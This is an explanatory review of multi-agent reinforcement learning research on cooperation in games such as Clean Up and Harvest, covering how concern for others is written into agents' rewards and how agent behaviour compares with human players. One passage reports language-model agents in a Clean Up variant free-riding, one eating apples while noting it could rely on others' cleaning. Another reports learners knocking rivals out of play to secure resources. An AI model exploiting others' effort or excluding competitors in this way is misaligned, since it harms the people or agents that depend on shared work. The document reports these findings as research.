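# Human-like social behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning: helping, yielding and reciprocity

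## What do the agents learn, and which of their behaviours are compared with human conduct?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents act in a shared environment and learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Since about 2017, researchers have used it to study cooperation. They build a small video-game world in which agents can help, obstruct or exploit one another, let the agents play it many thousands of times, and observe the behaviour that results. Some of this behaviour looks familiar, such as cleaning a river that everyone depends on or taking turns at a job that earns no reward. Researchers have compared it with human behaviour, in some cases by having people play the same game.

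Clean Up is the game that appears most often in this work. Five agents move around a grid with an apple orchard in one part and a river in another. An agent earns one point for each apple it eats. Pollution builds up in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it gets dirtier. Agents can clean the river but earn no points for doing so. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an episode in which one agent leaves the orchard for the river while it still has several uneaten apples in view. It gives up points it could have earned within seconds, and the apples that grow later will go to whichever agents are near them.

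Someone watching would probably call that considerate. Whether the word fits depends on what the agent has learned, and from what.

### Learning from reward

At each time step in this version of Clean Up, an agent observes a 15-by-15 window of coloured squares around itself. It then picks one of nine actions, which cover moving, turning, cleaning and firing a beam that fines another player. The game returns a number called the environment reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A neural network stores this rule, which is close to random before training.

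Most of the studies here use a method that also trains the network to predict future reward. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if more reward than predicted follows it, and less likely if less does. The agent is not told what the things in its environment, such as a river, are for.

Training aims to increase the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1, commonly 0.99. With γ = 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point now, and a point received 500 steps from now counts for less than 0.01. Episodes of Clean Up typically last 1,000 steps, so the agent gives little weight to apples that will only grow much later.

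With several learners, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which all players' actions jointly change a shared state over many steps and each player receives its own reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is harder than learning alone because each agent, as it improves, changes the world that the others are learning about. For example, staying in the orchard works well while two other agents clean, but becomes worthless once they learn to stop.

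What an agent learns also depends on whom it trains with. In self-play, its partners and opponents are copies of itself, so it may come to rely on habits that other agents don't share. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used self-play for the main training curves in *SocialJax*, a fast suite of such games, with one network controlling every player. Other experiments give each agent its own network, and McKee's team in 2020 drew five players at a time from a population of thirty.

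### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes with two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both testify than if they both stay silent.

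In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects with a single choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended such dilemmas to Markov games, where no single action, such as a step to the left, is cooperative in itself. Cooperation is a property of the whole policy, and usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a behaviour to count and a threshold that separates cooperation from defection. In one of the paper's games, two agents competed for apples and could knock each other out of the game for a while with a beam. Leibo's team classed policies that fired the beam rarely as cooperative and policies that fired it often as defecting. Every later claim that agents "cooperate" in such a game depends on a similar choice.

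### The two games

Clean Up comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). It is a public-goods problem, in which a player must give up something of their own to provide something everyone shares. In the original rules, a piece of waste appears in the river with probability one half at each step, until waste covers 40 per cent of it. No apples grow at that level, and every episode starts there, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. The cleaning tool has a short reach, so the cleaner has to leave the orchard. The fining beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. In the version for human players, it took 4 points from the shooter and 40 from the target, according to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021). Cooperating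 means cleaning, usually measured by the number of waste cells a player removes.

Harvest is slightly older and has no river. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced it as a model of fisheries and pastures, where a shared stock renews itself only if enough of it remains. In the 2018 version, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance per step of producing an apple if three or more apples are close by, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and no chance with none. If agents pick every apple in a cluster, none grow back there for the rest of the episode, so agents cooperate by limiting how much they pick.

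HarvestPatch, the variant that McKee's team used in 2020, arranges the apples in separate patches, each of which can die independently. This makes restraint easier to score, by how often a player eats the last apple in a patch, called "endangered", and how far it stays from other players while eating. Players can fine each other with a beam here too. In Perolat's original game, the beam instead removes its target from play for 25 steps.

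### Why selfish learners usually fail

A purely selfish learner trains on the environment reward alone. DeepMind's article likens such agents to *homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, and they do badly in these two games. In McKee and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the selfish populations began by fining one another constantly and learned to stop, but they improved no further, and their average group return in Clean Up was about −10 points. Selfish learners still do badly with newer software and learning methods. Guo and colleagues report that they had a return of 0 in Clean Up. In the same team's open version of Harvest, their return was 67, compared with 420 when every agent received the group's total as its reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose again found that selfish agents rarely clean, in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026).

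Incentives explain much of this, and the clearest numbers come from human players. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 participants play Clean Up in groups of five. They counted a player as a cleaner in any episode where the player spent at least 76 steps cleaning, then averaged the apples eaten by cleaners and by non-cleaners.

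| | This player cleans | This player does not |
|---|---|---|
| All four others clean | 372 apples | 466 apples |
| None of the others cleans | 150 apples | 110 apples |

A group of cleaners does more than three times as well as a group without any. But once the other four are cleaning, the fifth gains about 93 apples by stopping. Game theorists call this temptation greed and distinguish it from fear, the worry of being the only one who contributes. Fear is absent from the human data, since the lone cleaner did better than people in groups where nobody cleaned. Guo's team also found greed in their version of Clean Up, but they found fear in their versions of Harvest. There, one agent that strips the patches ruins the returns of everyone who holds back, so restraint is only worthwhile if the others show it too.

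Cleaning is also hard to learn. An apple gives an agent an immediate reward, while the benefits of cleaning come later and go mostly to others, so the training signal linking cleaning to reward is weak. Too little cleaning may also have no effect. In Guo's Clean Up, at least three agents must clean before apples grow, so an agent that happens to try cleaning alone learns that it brings no reward.

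Perolat's team found that a single agent on a small Harvest map learned to harvest sustainably, because any apple it spared was still there for it later, so lack of skill does not explain why groups fail. For roughly the first 900 episodes, agents in groups wandered, ate what they came across and left the stock healthy. Then they became good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed, until they were collecting less than half of what they had collected while moving at random. After about 1,500 episodes returns recovered, because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game with a beam, and with fewer of them eating at any moment the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the groups harvested far less sustainably. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes the recovery to exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. This result is the main reason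 to say only that selfish learners "usually" fail, since they can reach a good total in a way that few people would call cooperation.

Language models can free-ride too, as small networks trained from scratch do. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) puts language models into a variant of Clean Up and has them write down lessons after each trial. In one group of five copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, an agent recorded eating 39 apples without entering the river and noted that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup". Another agent in the same trial had cleared 49 cells and eaten nothing.

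### Helping, yielding and reciprocity as things an observer can count

Most of the comparison with people concerns helping, yielding and reciprocity. These everyday names suggest motives, so it helps to define each behaviour by what someone could observe in a recording of the game.

Helping means giving up some of one's own return to raise another agent's, so both the helper's loss and the other agent's gain need to be measured. In the human data on Clean Up, cleaning left the cleaner worse off and the group better off. Within a group, members ate about one apple fewer than the group's average for each unit of cleaning they did above its average, while groups that cleaned one unit more on average ate 3.7 more apples per member.

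Not every act of cleaning is help. The lone cleaner in the table averaged 150 apples, compared with about 110 under the alternative. On those averages, cleaning left it better off, and an act that does so is not help in this sense, however much others gain from it. Sparing apples in Harvest is not always help either. When Perolat's team gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, so its restraint preserved apples for its own later use.

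Group totals can also mislead. In the most productive Clean Up groups that Mohamed and colleagues trained, the two poorest of the five agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Even a measure designed for a particular behaviour can mislead. Guo's team score restraint in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map, and they point out that agents that never pick apples score very well.

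Yielding is giving up priority over a contested space or resource so that another agent can go first. The standard example is a driver who slows down to let another car merge. To identify yielding, an observer has to establish that both agents could have gone, that one of them held back, and that the other then went ahead. An agent that has just been removed from the game by a beam also lets its rival eat first, but it isn't yielding because it didn't choose to hold back. Keeping a distance from other agents isn't enough to show yielding either. McKee's team found in 2020 that agents trained to put more weight on others' rewards stayed further from their neighbours in HarvestPatch, but these agents may have been yielding or may have moved away because empty patches are better places to eat.

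An agent reciprocates when its treatment of another agent depends on how that agent has behaved, either towards it (direct reciprocity) or towards others (indirect reciprocity). Reciprocity is the hardest of the three behaviours to identify, because it depends on what the agent would have done if its partner had behaved differently. The observer therefore needs to compare cases in which the present situation is the same and only the partner's past behaviour differs.

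Turn-taking by agents can resemble people keeping track of who has done their share, even when it has a simpler cause. Hughes and colleagues scored it in 2025 by counting, each time a player entered the river, how many other turns had passed since that player's last one. The score is 0 if a single player does all the cleaning and 1 if all five rotate. The study's explanation for a high score is that the apples soon thin out when a cleaner walks back to the orchard, so someone leaving the river becomes a reliable cue to go and clean. A group could rotate perfectly on that cue with no player treating a shirker any differently from a hard worker. Its turn-taking would then be a convention, a regular way of coordinating that each agent follows because the others do. A social norm would also involve a sense of what one ought to do.

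### Three separate claims

Reports on these experiments tend to run together three statements that need different evidence.

One claim is that the behaviour occurs, meaning that trained agents clean, give way or reciprocate more than suitable comparison agents do, by a stated measure. Recordings of the game can establish this if the measure is sound.

Showing that agents behave like people requires having people play the same game, then comparing who acts, when, and under what conditions, as well as the total score. Many studies of cooperation had used the game Clean Up before an experiment with human players first made this comparison. In that experiment, both people and agents cleaned more and took turns more when players could tell one another apart than when everyone was anonymous.

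A match in behaviour does not establish the strongest claim, that agents and people behave alike for similar reasons. In the Clean Up study, the agents' training reward included a penalty that applied mainly when an agent had cleaned less than the group's average. The human participants had no such penalty. They reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8 when anonymous). This fits a concern for reputation, but it does not show that the concern works in people as the penalty works in the agents. Hughes's team say that other mechanisms might produce the same pattern, and that they do not claim reputation necessarily drives human cooperation in the game.

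## How is concern for others written into an agent's reward?

The penalty for cleaning less than average is one of many terms researchers have added to the rewards of learning agents. Most follow the idea from social psychology that people act on how they value payoffs, which may differ a good deal from the payoffs themselves.

The idea is part of interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. *Accommodation Processes in Close Relationships* (Rusbult, Verette and colleagues, 1991) explains it using conflict within couples. When one partner is rude, the other's first impulse is often to be rude in return. The "given matrix" lists how each partner would feel about every combination of responses if each considered only their own interests. But a person may also weigh concern for the partner, the future of the relationship or a promise to be supportive,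 and may then prefer a kind reply. These revised preferences make up the "effective matrix", and the change from the first matrix to the second is called transformation of motivation.

McKee and colleagues brought the scheme into reinforcement learning in 2020, replacing the given matrix with the environment reward and the transformation with a formula. These formulas are narrower than the original transformation because they add only concern for other agents' outcomes. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) count strategic considerations and long-term goals among the things that move people away from their gut preferences, but a learning agent already pursues its own long-term interest through the discounted return.

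Researchers also know more about the agents than about people, because someone programmed the transformation into the agents' reward. With people, researchers infer a transformation from choices that self-interest does not explain.

### Adding others' rewards

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 2 more points by defecting than by cooperating, and the partner gets 4 fewer.

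The simplest social-preference reward adds the other agents' average reward to the agent's own:

U = r_own + α · r_others

Here r_others is the mean reward of the other agents and α is a weight. In the example, giving up 2 points so that the partner gains 4 is worthwhile when α exceeds 1/2. Du and colleagues describe a common variant that blends the agent's own reward with the group's average. If the two weights in this blend add up to one, the group's weight must exceed two-thirds for cooperation to be worthwhile, because the agent's own reward makes up half of the group average in a two-player game.

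Social value orientation (SVO) expresses the same trade-off as an angle. Psychologists had been measuring SVO in people for decades when *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a new test in which a person repeatedly chooses how to divide money with someone else. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) give the scoring rule, which subtracts a midpoint of 50 from both the average amount given and the average amount kept. The score is the angle whose tangent is the first result divided by the second.

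For an agent, the designer runs this measurement backwards, picking an angle θ and then paying the agent accordingly:

U = cos θ · r_own + sin θ · r_others

At 0 degrees only the agent's own reward counts, at 45 degrees both count equally, and at 90 degrees only the others' reward counts. In the example, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ and defecting is worth 4 cos θ − 2 sin θ. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −2 cos θ + 4 sin θ and defecting is worth 0. In both cases cooperation is better once tan θ exceeds 1/2, at about 26.6 degrees. An agent at 25 degrees therefore defects against everybody, while an agent at 30 degrees cooperates with everybody, including a partner that defects every time.

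The weight on others can also be negative. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a scale on which 1 means valuing others' welfare as much as one's own, 0 means ignoring it, and −1 means valuing harm to others as much as one's own welfare. In the example, defecting is worth 6 points more than cooperating to a player at −1, compared with 2 points more to a selfish player at 0.

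The same SVO angle can represent different preferences, depending on how the reward is built. Mohamed and colleagues multiply the SVO sum by a strength and add it to the agent's own reward. At a strength of 1, a 45-degree agent counts its own points about 1.71 times and its partner's about 0.71 times. The ratio of its partner's weight to its own is below one half, so this agent would defect in the example, although its angle suggests equal concern for both players. The team met a similar problem in Escape Room, a game in which some agents must give up a point to pull a lever before others can leave and earn 10. One of their SVO agents had such a weak social term that pulling the lever still counted as a loss, and its group reached only about half of the best possible return.

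### Penalising unequal outcomes

Inequity aversion concerns the gaps between players' rewards. Hughes and colleagues took the formula in 2018 from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For agent i in a group of N, with the sums running over every other agent j, it is:

U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others, and β sets the penalty for earning more. Hughes's team informally call these penalties "envy" and "guilt". Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β in most people, though Hughes's team call the evidence mixed.

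In the example, defecting against a cooperator leaves the agent 6 points ahead and is worth 4 − 6β, compared with 2 for cooperating. The agent therefore cooperates once β exceeds 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −2 − 6α and defecting is worth 0. The agent defects whatever the weights, because both terms can only subtract from its reward.

| How the agent values the outcome | Both cooperate | Only the agent defects | Only the partner defects | Both defect |
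|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| SVO sum at 45 degrees | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −8 | 0 |

Two inequity-averse agents can still both keep defecting, because neither gains by cooperating while the other defects. Two agents that maximise the SVO sum at 45 degrees don't have this problem.

Tests of people also have to make this distinction. Someone who divides money evenly may want the largest total or the smallest gap, and UBC Sauder's *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider* lists a second set of questions meant to separate these motives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two motives favour different choices when the partner defects, since cooperating then raises the pair's total from 0 to 2 but creates a gap of 6 between their payoffs.

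The penalty for being behind can also make punishment attractive. Suppose players in the example can also use the original Clean Up fine, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. A cooperator who has just been exploited has −2 points and the defector has 4. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that gave Hughes's team their strongest results, the cooperator values this outcome at −32. If it fires, it has −3 points and the defector has −46, and it values that outcome at about −5. So the agent punishes the defector without needing any notion of a broken rule.

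### Aiming at a particular split

McKee's team used the SVO angle differently. In their formula the angle is a target, and the agent pays a penalty for missing it:

U = r_own − w · |θ_target − θ_observed|, where θ_observed = arctan(r_others / r_own)

As a result, the agent's own reward keeps its full weight in the formula whatever the target. McKee's "altruistic" agents, with a target of 90 degrees, still earned a full point for each apple, whereas under the weighted sum they would earn nothing from their own apples.

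This formula does not work for the Prisoner's Dilemma as it stands. Mutual defection gives zero divided by zero, and when one player exploits the other, both angles are negative, about −27 degrees for the exploiter and −63 for the victim. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Fairness over Equality* that a negative angle can come from an agent that profits while others lose or from one that loses while others profit.

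Adding 2 to every payoff avoids the difficulty without changing either player's incentives. The observed angle is then 45 degrees when both players do the same thing, 0 for a player who exploits the other and 90 for a player who is exploited. With a 45-degree target, the agent receives no penalty for matching its partner and a penalty of w times 45 degrees for any mismatch. If angles are measured in radians, the agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors once w exceeds about 2.55. With a 90-degree target and the same w, it cooperates with everyone.

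An agent set to 45 degrees cooperates unconditionally if its reward is the weighted sum, but behaves like the inequity-averse agent if 45 degrees is a target. Demir's team also note this about the target version, which at 45 degrees rewards being equal with the rest of the group. Papers call both versions SVO, so a reader comparing "prosocial" agents has to check the formula.

### From one choice to a thousand steps

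In Clean Up, players eat apples at different moments. If the formulas compared rewards step by step, every agent would be ahead of the others at the instant it ate and level with them one step later. Hughes's team therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

e_t = γλ · e_(t−1) + r_t

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly past rewards fade. The running totals replace the raw rewards in the two penalty terms, while the agent's own reward r is unchanged. McKee's team smooth rewards the same way before computing the angle.

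Smoothing means that even a small weight can have a large effect. A β of 0.05 would not deter an agent from exploiting a cooperator in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where doing so would still be worth 3.7 points, against 2 for cooperating. In Clean Up, however, the penalty recurs at every step for as long as the gap lasts. If the running total keeps 97.5 per cent of its value from one step to the next and nobody else eats, the penalties for eating a single apple add up to about 2 points, or about 1.4 after discounting at 0.99, which is more than the 1 point the apple is worth.

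This arithmetic helps to explain why, as Mohamed and colleagues report, their inequity-averse agents in Clean Up stopped eating altogether when the penalty for being ahead was strong. The running total also understates how well off cleaners are. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than one that has just eaten, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

All these formulas require the other agents' rewards. A designer can supply them in a simulation, but people don't see one another's rewards. Mohamed's team tried having agents estimate them instead. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it observed and did, then applied that prediction to what it saw happen to others to estimate what it would have earned in their place. One version also estimated what each agent could expect to earn next, which corrected the misjudgement of cleaners. In Clean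 Up with the whole map visible, agents using estimates produced about as much as agents given the true rewards, and under inequity aversion they produced more. When agents saw only a small window around themselves, the forward-looking estimates of the others' prospects were wrong, and cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed.

### Installed goals and discovered means

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent has only two moves, and the designer's choice of angle determines which one gives the higher reward before training begins. Above 26.6 degrees, that move is cooperation. An experiment showing that prosocial agents learn to cooperate is therefore mostly a check that the learning algorithm works.

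An agent has more to learn in Clean Up than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The SVO formula has no term for rivers or waste, so an agent that gains when others eat apples still has to discover that apples grow faster when the river is clean, and that it can clean the river. The goal of raising others' rewards is built into its reward, and it learns to clean as a means to that goal. The reputation penalty in the 2025 study with human players is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma case, because it refers to cleaning directly.

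*Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) uses a table of weights, set by the designer, to specify how much each agent "cares about" each of the others. In one test, three agents each had to reach a landmark, everyone's reward depended equally on everyone's success, and the researchers slowed one agent down. Another agent learned to push the slow one to a landmark before going to its own. The agent discovered this way of helping without any specific reward for pushing, because the weights made the slow agent's success part of its own reward.

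To tell whether a goal written into the reward caused a behaviour, researchers must also train agents without that goal. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Clean Up. In all ten runs where both agents received the pair's average reward, one ended up cleaning while the other benefited from its work. The same happened in all ten runs with purely selfish rewards, so the shared reward did not create this split, though it did increase the total amount of cleaning by roughly half.

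Mohamed and colleagues used another control because adding a social term also changes the overall size of the reward, which can affect learning by itself. They trained SVO agents at 0 degrees, whose extra term contains only their own reward. In Harvest, these agents scored highest on a measure that combines how much the group produces with how evenly its members share it. A better score on this measure in Harvest is therefore weak evidence that concern for others caused the improvement.

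Inferring the preference from behaviour is harder still. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* tries to estimate each agent's altruism weight from recordings of the group's behaviour. The method assumes that agents act near-optimally, know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Even under these assumptions, the behaviour may be consistent with a wide range of weights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, steady cooperation would show only that the weight is at least 1/2. If the partner always cooperated too, an inequity-averse agent would also have cooperated throughout.

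### Fairness, unequal roles and guilt

The weighted sum takes no account of how evenly the points fall, and inequity aversion puts no value on what others earn except through the gap. Wei and colleagues combine the two concerns in one formula, which economists know as a constant-elasticity utility function:

U = (α · R_own^ρ + (1 − α) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the return, so the comparison includes future rewards. α measures selfishness, and an agent with α = 1 counts only its own return. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, so algebraically this is where inequality stops mattering, although Wei's team give that point as ρ = 0. As ρ falls, a low return for either agent lowers the value more, and for very negative ρ the value approaches the lower of the two returns. The formula cannot handle negative returns directly, so the team compute gains and losses separately and subtract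 one from the other.

The values chosen for Clean Up were α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, the agent's reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 2 for cooperating with a cooperator and about −0.33 for defecting against one. Against a defector, it is about 0.67 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The agent therefore cooperates unconditionally, despite the fairness component in its reward.

Wei's team tested it on pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. Lowering the coefficient α increased the amount of cleaning, but at very low values the agents split the work and the apples very unevenly. Lowering the coefficient ρ spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total much.

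Demir and colleagues deal with agents whose circumstances differ. In their example, the second of two prisoners has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first prisoner stays silent and the second testifies, the first serves three years and the second serves five. Inequity aversion would then penalise the first prisoner for serving less time, despite that prisoner having been betrayed.

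Their main correction rescales each agent's running total so that 0 is the lowest value that total has reached so far and 1 is the highest. This puts the betrayed prisoner at 0 and the betrayer at 1. A separate multiplier strengthens the social term for agents with more influence over the environment. The team also replaced full knowledge of others' rewards with estimates, which agents update and share when they can see one another.

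The uncorrected formulas worked poorly when Demir's team trained ten agents in Harvest, five earning 0.5 points per apple and five earning 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for earning less than others that they stopped moving. With the target version of SVO, they appeared to aim their beams at the high earners, since removing a high earner narrows the gap. The corrected versions eliminated this difference between the two groups.

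Rescaling builds in a judgement, however. It treats the low earner's smaller apple rewards as part of its normal range rather than as unfair. That suits a designer who wants to detect defection, but someone who thinks the unequal pay is itself unfair would want to keep the gap.

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) use "guilt" for a penalty on gambles that turn out badly for a partner, unlike Hughes's penalty on being ahead. Two agents take turns choosing, for both of them, between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely results, drawn separately for each agent. If the chooser gambles and the partner's result falls below the lottery's average, the chooser loses w times the shortfall. Suppose the lottery pays 30 or 10. A partner who draws 10 is 10 below the average, so the chooser loses 10w, even if it also drew 10. If both draw 10, Hughes's penalty would be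 zero because the agents are level.

Before the draw, this chooser faces an expected penalty of 5w. The term therefore penalises gambling with someone else's money, and a large enough w alone makes the agent cautious.

Mehta and Shah's new step was to estimate w from the reported happiness of 40 people who had played a similar game. They set it to 1.118, which is how much further a participant's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option 45.9 per cent of the time, close to the human players' 48.4 per cent. Agents trained with w = 1 chose it 39.8 per cent of the time, and those trained without the penalty 10.1 per cent.

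This is weak evidence for a guilt weight calibrated to humans. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt effect and with one several times larger. The estimate is also in points of happiness, while the formula applies it to points of payment. Each condition had only one training run, so the gap between 1 and 1.118 could reflect the weight or chance. Although the paper's subtitle calls the method "neurally grounded", the estimate uses choices and happiness ratings, not brain data.

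### Letting the preference evolve

In all of these formulas, a person chooses the weights, often by trying several and keeping those with the best group return, as McKee's team did for w. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used simulated natural selection instead in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. A very small neural network took the players' smoothed rewards and computed a bonus or penalty, which was added to the agent's environment reward. Agents learned their policies from the combined reward, while the reward networks mutated and competed over a longer period.

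The method failed when each agent had its own reward network and met others at random. Networks spread if their agents got high returns, so selfish networks took over, and groups in Clean Up did no better than groups with no social term, which ended with a return of about zero. The method worked if cooperative agents were matched with one another. It also worked if all five players in an episode had the same reward network and networks were selected by the group's total return, while policies were still selected by individual return. Either change did about as well as the hand-written inequity aversion of 2018.

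The evolved reward networks also differed between the games. In Clean Up, a simple network was enough, and Wang's team interpreted it as making other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two main weights grew large with opposite signs, which the team interpreted as a more complicated preference that also guards against others taking too much.

Those preferences evolved rather than being set by hand like McKee's angles. But the researchers still chose to select reward networks by the group's return, or to match cooperators with cooperators, and concern for others did not evolve without one of those choices.

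## Do agents rewarded for others' success learn to help?

Agents whose reward depends heavily on others' outcomes do learn to clean rivers and leave apples unpicked, but often a few of them do most of the work or get most of the food. The fullest early evidence comes from McKee and colleagues, who in 2020 trained populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch and Clean Up. They drew five agents at random for each episode, so each agent's group kept changing.

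In the uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target angle of 0 degrees (selfish), 45 (prosocial) or 90 (altruistic). For each game, the team trained four of these populations at each angle and 80 mixed populations, in which the agents' angles varied around an average between 15 and 75 degrees.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total return | Clean Up: equality |
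|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Equality here is one minus the Gini coefficient, so it is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent earns everything. It means little in the Clean Up populations that earned almost nothing.

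In Clean Up, moderate concern for others achieved almost nothing, and returns rose only once the average angle reached 60 degrees. The formula probably explains part of this, because McKee's 45-degree agents aim for an equal split, which they also achieve if they all get nothing. The prosocial populations in HarvestPatch fit this explanation, since they had the highest equality of all but a total only 13 per cent above that of the selfish populations.

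The strength of the penalty may also have held the prosocial agents back. McKee's team chose it by testing altruistic populations, then used the same strength for all agents. Guo and colleagues did the same when they tried this reward in their suite of nine games. In their version of Clean Up, the return was 0.02 at 0 degrees, 51 at 45 degrees, 1,060 at 67.5 degrees and 1,411 at 90 degrees, and in all nine games it was highest at 90. These results confirm that strong concern for others raises the total return, but neither study shows how well 45-degree agents could do with a penalty tuned for them.

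### Sparing apples, spreading out and leaving early

To see how agents achieved the higher returns, McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from one mixed population in each game. They picked each population at random from those that had done well. Both had an average angle of 75 degrees and a standard deviation of 7.5. The team estimated how much each behaviour changed with an agent's target angle. The reward had no term for any of these behaviours.

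| Behaviour | Change per degree | p-value | Change over 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the last apple in a patch (score from 0 to 1) | 0.0065 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Distance kept from other agents | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| Pollution cleaned per episode | 1.68 | 0.001 | 25 |
| Apples still in view on leaving to clean | 0.028 | below 0.001 | 0.42 |

The first two rows come from HarvestPatch. An agent scores 1 for sparing if it never eats the last apple in a patch, and close to 0 if it eats the last apple in every patch at the start. Keeping apart also protects the apples, because several agents in one patch can strip it before any of them moves on.

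The other two rows come from Clean Up. Agents with higher angles cleaned more and tended to leave for the river while there were still apples to eat. A group that waits until the orchard is empty has to go without food while it cleans. The tendency to leave early remained when the researchers controlled for how often each agent went to the river, but it was slight. The last column shows a difference of less than half an apple between an agent one standard deviation above the average angle and one the same distance below it.

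These comparisons are between agents that already gave others' success a good deal of weight and agents that gave it even more, within one successful population per game. They also don't show how much reward an agent gave up with each act. In HarvestPatch, an agent that keeps its distance is more likely to eat whatever grows back from the apple it spared. Cleaning is a clearer case of help, because the cleaner has to leave the food.

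McKee's team also compared the agents' target angles with the angles of the reward splits they actually experienced. Each extra degree in the target was associated with an increase in the observed angle of 1.51 degrees in HarvestPatch and 2.08 in Clean Up. But the observed angles were below the targets, and the team concluded that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets would suggest.

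Some of that shortfall is unavoidable. If all five agents earn the same, each observes an angle of 45 degrees, whatever its target. The richest agent in a group can never observe more than 45 degrees, because it earns at least as much as the others' average. A group with an average target of 75 degrees that shares its apples evenly therefore misses its targets by an average of at least 30 degrees.

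### When everyone is an altruist

At 90 degrees, this problem becomes severe. Each agent aims for the others to earn reward and for itself to earn none, and the five cannot all achieve that. In HarvestPatch, the altruistic populations had the highest total return but an equality score of only 0.29, compared with 0.90 for the selfish populations. A population would also score 0.29 if 29 per cent of its agents shared all the reward equally and the rest earned nothing.

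McKee and colleagues explain that most of the altruists served the group while a few specialised in collecting the apples. An agent that serves avoids the penalty because others are earning and it is not. An agent that collects incurs the penalty but still gets the full value of its apples. The researchers describe the collectors as taking on the "burden" of being selfish. They also cite Kelley and Thibaut's observation that when one person sets out to benefit another, the other often does better by accepting.

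Fixed roles are also risky when the agents' groups change. Suppose that 9 of the 30 agents only collect apples and the other 21 only serve. About one in seven random groups of five would then have no collector, and their members would be preserving apples that nobody eats.

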